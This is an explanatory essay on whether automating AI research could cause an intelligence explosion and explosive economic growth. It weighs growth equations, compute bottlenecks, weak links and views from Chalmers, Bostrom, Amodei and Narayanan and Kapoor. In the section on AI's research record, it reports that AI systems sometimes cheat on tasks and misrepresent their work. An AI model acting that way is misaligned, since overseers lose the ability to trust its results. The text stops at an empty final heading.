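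In drug development, by contrast, researchers have to test a treatment in patients to learn whether it works, which may take years. Questions in management and politics often have no agreed answer to check against. Epoch's trials on its own staff's work fit this pattern, since models did better at defined tasks than at judgment. The pattern isn't perfect, because in 2026 the reliability of AI on Playground's robot benchmarks also rose more in three months than it had in the whole previous year. Those benchmarks have clear conditions for success, but moving objects is a very different task from number theory. AI research itself includes some work that is as easy to check as a proof and some that depends on judgment.

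## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

The main reason to expect a sharp turn is that AI could take over the research that improves AI. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. This loop could lead to anything from a modest speed-up to an intelligence explosion, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

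The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing breaking German codes during the Second World War, published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that there "would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called this machine the last invention that people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

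Good's conclusion is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine might take ten years to design one that is only 1% better. If its successors did the same, progress would be far slower than it is today. As Ord points out, Good's argument depends on repeating the process, with each AI creating the next. Whether this becomes an explosion depends on how much better each AI is than the last and how long it takes to create, and Good didn't estimate either.

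### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was his name for a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were:

1. There will be AI before long.
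2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a government ban on the research. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument could succeed even if years of progress never happen within months.

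Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that a machine can't do what a brain does, which is the usual objection.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they copied a human brain neuron by neuron, they might have no idea how to improve the copy. Chalmers therefore required an "extendible" method, one that people can keep improving to get more intelligent systems. Training a model seems to be extendible, since developers have repeatedly built better models by using more computing power and better techniques. Training can also produce a model that does better than the people whose writing it learned to imitate. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, and in mathematics this has taken them past the best humans.

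The third premise is the most doubtful. It relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, the machine after 49 generations will be more than 100 times as good as the first. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the machines will keep improving for ever, but none will be more than about 21% better than the first. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could stop the process, but thought them unlikely.

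### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turns the question into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a problem becomes twice as hard and the number of equally good researchers also doubles, progress continues at the same speed.

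At first, people supply nearly all the optimization power. Bostrom calls the moment when the system itself begins to supply most of it the crossover. If optimization power then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, what happens next depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence does, intelligence grows by the same fixed amount every year.
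- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be fairly low around the human level, partly because a machine that could read might quickly absorb whole libraries, and its owners could buy it more hardware. But he had no measurements of recalcitrance, and anyone can explain any rate of progress afterwards by choosing a suitable value for it. Economists have since replaced the ratio with an equation whose terms they can try to estimate.

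### A growth equation for AI research

The equation comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) L^λ

A is the level of the software, such as how much useful work a program gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the rate of growth as a proportion of the current level:

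growth rate = L^λ / A^β

This has the same form as Bostrom's ratio, with L^λ as the optimization power and A^β as the recalcitrance. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β. When effort grows steadily, the software level doubles r times each time effort doubles. Doubling effort therefore multiplies the software level by about 2.3 if r = 1.2, and by about 1.6 if r = 0.7.

As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the equation gives

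growth rate = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, improvements come more and more slowly.

The table assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling of the software level takes 100 days. At r = 1.2, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2 with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.3 (about 1.23) times as long as the last.

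| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 87 days | 100 days | 123 days |
| Third | 76 days | 100 days | 152 days |
| Fifth | 57 days | 100 days | 230 days |
| Tenth | 29 days | 100 days | 650 days |
| All of them | About 772 days | No end | No end |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 772 days. That can't happen, so the equation must stop applying before then. The table still shows how much depends on whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1.

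Even if r is below 1, research effort could jump when AI takes over the research, causing a large temporary speed-up that people at the time might well call an intelligence explosion. Suppose that r is 0.7 and the switch to AI makes the workforce ten times as large overnight. Software would then improve five times as fast at first (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The pace would gradually fall, returning to its old level when the software was about 215 times as efficient as at the switch. If software efficiency had been doubling every four and a half months, this would take nearly a year and a half. The old pace would have produced a 14-fold gain in that time.

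Writers on this subject disagree about what counts as "recursive self-improvement". In a METR (2026) note, two economists explain that some people use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement, while others require faster-than-exponential growth, or AI that improves without any human help. The economists avoid the term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Today's AI companies plainly have recursive self-improvement by the loosest definition, but this implies very little about r.

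### A warning from 22 researchers

The most prominent recent version of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026. It concludes that preliminary evidence suggests automating AI research and development (R&D) could trigger such an explosion. The 22 include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped to invent modern neural networks. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity.

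They focus on software improvements because a company can use a better model for AI research almost at once, whereas a new chip factory may take years to build.

The paper's most striking evidence comes from Anthropic. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. OpenAI has reported similar changes. According to GovAI, a research organisation that published a summary of the paper, OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

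The 26% is Anthropic's own figure, from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it doesn't mean research became 26% faster. Some of the work may be experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before AI made them easy. A company's most routine tasks are also the easiest to hand over to AI, and they may contribute least to its progress.

Chan and colleagues then estimate how large an AI workforce could be. They say OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading companies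 currently employ only thousands of researchers.

This calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts computing power that a company needs for its customers and its experiments. 20 million copies of one model might produce many of the same ideas, so they could contribute much less than 20 million different people.

### How fast would progress become?

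Chan and colleagues base r on Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. Chan and colleagues average the exponents across the subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate then rises with A^0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on an estimate of how quickly better software currently reduces the computing power needed for training.

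For the pace to rise tenfold, the software level must double about 8.5 times. The authors add up the lengths of nine doublings to be on the safe side:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

So about a year and a half after AI took over the research, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This estimate is cautious in that it leaves out any immediate speedup from adding millions of AI researchers, but it also assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows the work.

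By the same equation, the software level would become infinite less than two months after the pace had risen tenfold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down at this limit, since some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can run only so fast. They also note that researchers have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth they now predict.

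The estimates of r are also very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from about 0.7 to 2.1 in the first subfield, 0.4 to 2.7 in the second and 1.1 to 3.2 in the third, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. For example, they measured research effort by counting people who published papers in a field, which misses useful work done in neighbouring fields.

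The λ estimate of 1.40 looks suspicious, because it means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress. One would expect less than twice as much, since researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The likeliest explanation, which Chan and colleagues raise themselves, is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains when a developer has a lot of computing power and much smaller ones when it has little. With a fixed stock of chips, such inventions would help less, and r would be lower.

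Even with the same r, the acceleration could be much slower. If λ and β were both half as large, their ratio wouldn't change, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 2.7 years. It would also require software more than 100,000 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 370 times in the original calculation. Whether so much improvement is possible depends on physical limits that nobody knows well. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that efficiency could rise by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ after AI takes over AI research, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Even the low estimate exceeds the required improvement, though by less than a factor of ten.

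Other omissions could make r higher. Most estimates cover only pretraining, not improvements to later training or to the tools that models use. Counting researchers also misses gains in quality, since a million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would have. The paper therefore gives good reason to take a strong feedback loop seriously, but its figure of a year and a half illustrates what would happen under particular assumptions and isn't a forecast.

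### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would require extraordinary growth, so supporters of the hypothesis need very strong evidence. He doubts the hypothesis mainly because good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Drug development and agriculture show the same pattern. A machine that improved itself would also use up the easy improvements first.

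Thorstad is right that research on chips became much harder, but chips improved so quickly that r was still high. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Over roughly the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about five. If chips could have done all the research on better chips, this feedback loop would easily have been strong enough to accelerate.

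But Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment, so the r for researchers alone would be lower. Chips are also an unusually favourable example. The same economists' figures for the productivity of the whole US economy imply an r of about 0.3. AI software could resemble either case, and the existing estimates for it lie between the two, close to 1.

Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvement in what programs can do. In chess, for example, ratings have risen by a roughly constant number of points each time computers became several times faster. This objection depends heavily on the unit of measurement, which, as with Epoch's index, affects whether returns appear to diminish. A 400-point lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a rating that rises steadily corresponds to odds that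 rise exponentially.

### Will AI researchers run out of computing power?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company had twenty million AI systems doing research but no more chips than before, their experiments might have to wait a long time to run.

Economists often describe a combination of two inputs with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution. If computing power is fixed, labour and computing power count equally, and a company multiplies its research labour by x, the pace of research rises by a factor of

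(½ + ½ x^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) shows how well labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, like cooks and ovens. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, and reports that even an unlimited number of "superintelligent God-like AIs" would then speed up software research only about 30-fold. The formula above gives nearly the same result:

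| Research labour | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as much | 2.1 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 10 times as much | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as much | 6 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times | 2 times |

The limit at ρ = −0.2 would still allow a 30-fold speed-up, enough to fit a year's progress into about 12 days, but there would be no explosion at ρ = −1.

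In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when replacement is fairly easy and near 0 when it is impossible. Their basic method produced an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that computing power would hardly hold back an intelligence explosion. But when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this one is close enough to 0 to suggest that the two inputs can't replace each other at all.

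An example shows why that assumption matters so much. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and then makes its software ten times as efficient. It can now run 1,000 of the old experiments a month. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar argument that better algorithms could keep making experiments and training runs faster. But the company will also use the more efficient software to train a model that is effectively ten times as large. If ideas must be tested at a fixed fraction of the newest model's size, each experiment also becomes effectively ten times as large, and the company is back to 100 a month.

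Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, so a developer doesn't have to train a full-sized model for every idea. AI might get much better at such predictions. But some ideas that work well in small models fail in large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data from the companies.

The same disagreement affects how people interpret today's productivity gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's claim that AI would need to raise productivity roughly ten times more than it had so far to double the overall pace of progress, or about 40-fold if the existing gain really was fourfold. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, guesses that researchers would need to work only about five times as fast. In the formula above with ρ = −0.2, five times as much labour roughly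 doubles the pace, while 40 times as much raises it about 4.5-fold. Anthropic's claim therefore implies that computing power limits progress much more than ρ = −0.2 would suggest, or that extra productivity on the tasks Anthropic measured doesn't help research very much.

### Tasks that AI can't take over

Even with plenty of chips, tasks that still need people could limit how fast AI development goes. By Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers with several processors, if AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job becomes at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times as fast when AI does 26% of the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Automating the last few per cent therefore adds far more speed than automating the first quarter. The real gain can be larger than these figures because AI also helps people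 with tasks it can't finish alone.

Anthropic has already run into this kind of bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was writing most of the code, the speed of human review held the company back. Engineers might let AI do more of the reviewing, but they would then have to trust its reviews.

A fixed limit stops an explosion, but the limit may keep rising. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which improvements in one area of research help the others and higher output pays for more research. Chan and colleagues conclude from this model that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion, even if humans still have to do some of the tasks.

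Amdahl's law explains how this is possible. If the share of work that needs people halves every year, the maximum speed doubles every year. Anthropic's figures imply that this share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, and at that rate it would halve about once a year. But two measurements can't establish a trend, and the remaining tasks may be different in kind from those already automated.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The paper responds to the view of several well-known researchers that AI has so far picked only low-hanging fruit. The robot would be very productive on its first day in an orchard, but that first harvest would be a poor guide to how many apples it could pick from the upper branches.

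Time is another bottleneck. The largest training runs take three months or more, and extra researchers cannot cut that to a few hours. Ord shows that infinite progress in finite time requires the interval between generations to shrink towards zero. If each generation took three months, there would be only eight in two years, however much each one improved on the last. That would rule out a literal mathematical singularity, but eight generations could still be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense if each was a large step. Developers can also keep improving an existing model by training it further.

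Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the internet will not supply enough new text to support even the current rate of progress. In programming and mathematics, models can also learn from their own successful attempts at problems. AI research partly allows this too, because an agent can make a change and measure whether the model improves.

None of these objections seems decisive today. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The two economists in METR's note list bottlenecks and other reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. For example, AI might get better at research without improving much at other things. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming. Their judgment is fair, but it leaves a long acceleration possible without showing that one is likely.

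### AI's record as an AI researcher

AI's practical research skills have improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce the results of existing research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though they note that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

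Chan and colleagues also report that in some situations AI has been better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But they list serious weaknesses. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or can't finish without human help. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. And AI systems that score well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive in real work.

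A harder test would be to ask a model to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. The test would be fair only if the model had never seen that method, since otherwise it could succeed by remembering it.

L in the growth equation should measure useful research, not hours of activity, so the quality of AI's research matters. Twenty million AI workers who write excellent code but pursue poor ideas would count as far fewer than twenty million in L. In Epoch's trials on its own staff's work, models struggled to design good experiments and sometimes mistook their own errors for discoveries.

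But an AI might speed up research even without good judgment, if a few people chose the ideas and it tested a thousand of them. Research might progress a lot before limited human attention and computing power held it back.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two common interpretations of this evidence. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see a more ordinary change, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Those languages also helped programmers write better programming languages, and no intelligence explosion followed. The difference this time may be that AI can replace a growing part of the programmer's own work, whereas a new programming language still needed somebody to use it.

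### When could it happen?

Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's time horizons, which they say have doubled about every three months since 2024, and find that by mid-2028 AI might complete research projects that last several months. They call such extrapolations tentative, but say that even full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously". Meeting this forecast would not necessarily mean that AI could do all the research, because a model that succeeded at such projects half the time would still need someone to check which ones had succeeded.

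AI's rapid progress in mathematics is weaker evidence for an early date than it might seem, because an experiment in AI research may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a model can't check the result line by line as it can a proof. Lowering pretraining loss is a clear target, though, so parts of AI research could follow mathematics fairly soon.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can also differ because they combine two separate questions. Someone might put the chance of AI taking over nearly all AI research by 2029 at 60%, and the chance that r would then be above 1 with no serious bottleneck at 50%. Together these imply a 30% chance of an explosion beginning by then. Another person could agree about what the models will be able to do but put the second probability at only 10% because of limited computing power, which implies a 6% chance. Better models will help to settle the first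 question. Settling the second would require a company to give some of its teams many more AI researchers without more chips, and publish how much faster they progressed.

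## Would a very capable machine transform everything?

The fifth claim is that the machine will change the whole world. Nobody can measure "everything", so economists usually ask the narrower question of whether AI could cause explosive growth, commonly defined as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double about every 2.6 years and be almost 14 times as large after a decade.

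This is a demanding test. The internet changed daily life without passing it, since growth rates hardly moved. But if output grew at 30% a year, few people would deny that the world was being transformed.

### How growth could explode

The argument for explosive growth starts from the idea that the number of workers limits growth now. In a standard economic model, about a third of all income goes to the owners of machines and the rest goes to workers. If a country doubles its machines but has the same number of workers, its output rises by only about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)), because many of the new machines have nobody to run them. Doubling both would double output.

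AI that could do people's jobs could make economic growth speed up. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) points out that growth sped up over most of the last 10,000 years because labour, machines and technology all increased with output. This loop weakened when richer families stopped having more children, but AI would restore it because companies could spend their profits on more AI workers. Twice the output would also pay for twice the research, and with better technology, output would then more than double.

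Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a similar argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They conclude that growth could plausibly become about ten times as fast as it is now if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident that it will.

Replacing workers would not be enough by itself. Suppose that machines do all the work, that each dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, that owners reinvest 20% of output and that 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines, and therefore output, grows by

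0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.03

or 3% a year, which is no faster than today. To reach 30%, each dollar's worth of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year. If owners reinvested half of output, 70 cents would do. Explosive growth therefore also requires machines that become much better or cheaper, or owners who reinvest far more. Supporters expect AI research to supply the better machines.

### Weak links

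The main objection is that Amdahl's law applies to the whole economy as well as to AI research, so the tasks that don't speed up limit the overall speedup. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim, five to read the documents and five to inspect the damage. If AI reads the documents instantly and the inspection still takes five days, the whole process is twice as fast. If AI did nine of the ten days' work instantly, the process would be ten times as fast.

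An economy is more flexible than one insurer, because people can move to other jobs and buy different things. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for what happens if AI makes one part of the economy infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is that part's share of total spending before the change, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. When σ is below 1, every task is essential to some degree.

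| Part that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| A third of the economy | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

At σ = 0.5, the formula gives the same answers as the insurance example. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They treat half of all labour as work that people do by thinking, and employers' spending on it is roughly a third of the economy. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in all of this work would raise output by less than a fifth.

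Economists call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's favourite example. The computer on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but office workers are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

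The formula probably understates the gain in the long run. It holds the rest of the economy fixed, although office workers who lost their jobs could move into building or nursing. People also redesign work to avoid a weak link. A dishwasher, for example, sprays plates with hot water and detergent instead of scrubbing them as a person would. Over decades, such redesign makes tasks easier to replace and so raises σ. The table shows how much a higher σ matters.

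Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, with AI taking over tasks in both production and research. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at their historical rate in US business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without acceleration. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

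These dates depend on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly tasks had been automated in the past by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the yearly advantage of machines over people in US business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The general result about weak links doesn't depend on that estimate.

Weak links do much less to limit harm to an economy. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single link can be very costly, so a criminal with an AI that was superhuman only at programming could do great harm by hacking the financial system. An AI might therefore change the world for the worse well before it could do most jobs.

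### A machine that leaves no task behind

People who expect explosive growth reply that a fully general machine would leave no weak links. If s is 1, the formula divides by zero and output has no limit. Economists on the other side accept this. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who applied the weak-link argument to AI in 2019, also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only when no essential task still needs a human.

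Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when the first claim, that one system can do every task, will come true. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considered, mainly because he or she expects automation earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

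The tasks that matter most here are physical. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, automating every remote job would greatly increase output but probably wouldn't cause explosive growth, because most jobs also require physical actions. The best general models still can't reliably get a robot to load a dishwasher, so physical work is far from automated. AI might ease this limit before robots are good, though, because it could talk an untrained person through rewiring a house. That would make skilled physical work less scarce, but each job would still need a person to do it.

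Some tasks may stay with people even if machines can do them. Jones and Tonetti list work that people are likely to do for decades, including looking after a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. A machine could already throw a ball faster than any pitcher, but spectators pay to watch a person do it.

A preference of this kind could hold back measured growth without stopping factories from making a thousand times as many goods. As goods became almost free, people would spend most of their money on the few services that still needed a person, and output of those services would grow slowly. The economist William Baumol described a mild version of this in the 1960s, when he observed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Economists might therefore record growth well below 30% even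 in an economy with almost unlimited manufactured goods and medicines.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects a great deal from AI but has also described in detail what would slow it down. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an AI that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works through a computer, runs as millions of copies and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

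Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He borrows a way of thinking from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that is short of something else may gain little from more intelligence. His list of what else it might be short of has five items:

- Speed: cells grow, animals age and people answer messages at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
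- Data: particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity: some systems are chaotic, and a better mind can predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People: laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI that respected them would have to wait. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
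- Physics: nothing travels faster than light, and every computation uses some energy.

He expects all but the last of these to loosen with time. An AI that had to wait for animal experiments might invent a test on cells in a dish that gave the same answer. Progress would be slow at first and speed up as the AI found ways around each obstacle.

Amodei is most hopeful about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

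The CRISPR example is good evidence that some discoveries could have come earlier if somebody had thought of them, but it is weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up. People notice missed chances only after somebody has made the discovery, and they don't see the many ideas that looked equally promising and would have failed.

Amodei repeats this definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on AI's dangers. In 2024 he thought such an AI might come as early as 2026. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put the country of geniuses just a few years away.

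### A drug that has to wait for its patients

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a useful test of Amodei's list. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, chose the target protein and found a promising molecule in about a year and a half, finishing in early 2021. This work often takes several years. The company then had to test the molecule in people.

*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) reports that the company has treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well.

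The drug would then have taken about ten and a half years from the start of the search to approval, or about nine if an AI had designed it instantly. The disease damages the lungs slowly, so doctors have to follow patients for many months to see whether a treatment helps, however well the drug is designed.

AI could still help in ways that this calculation doesn't include. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI designed drugs so well that half of them succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, although each would take as long as before. Companies can also run many trials at once if they have enough patients and money. Human testing therefore delays the first results of an AI breakthrough by years, but it limits the number of new drugs that follow much less. Rentosertib was also chosen in 2021 or earlier, so its case provides little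 evidence of how well a 2026 model could design a drug or a trial.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on people and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue against treating AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI.

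Their follow-up essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI will not have sudden effects at any level of ability. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb worked, and it changed the war at once, but they expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately transformative. Companies would still have to turn it into useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments would have to change laws. This took decades with electricity and computers. During the Industrial Revolution, yearly economic growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long.

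Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (what a system can do in a test) from power (what people allow it to do). An AI might know enough to run medical experiments on large numbers of people, but it can't replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run them. On this view, OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work describes the state of the world as much as the AI.

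The history of electricity is a weaker guide than they suggest. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their workshops around them, while a company can start using a new AI model over the internet the same day. AI can also do some of the adapting, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's old records. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. But AI can't easily speed up a court case about who pays for its mistakes, or make patients trust it. Their argument is strongest in medicine, law and government, and weakest where a new company can sell a finished product.

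They have made the exception to their view clearer over time. In 2025 they conceded that AI might improve itself without limit, and that this could have some sudden effects even if most industries adopted AI slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He argued that even then, nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

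### AI in the US economy in late 2026

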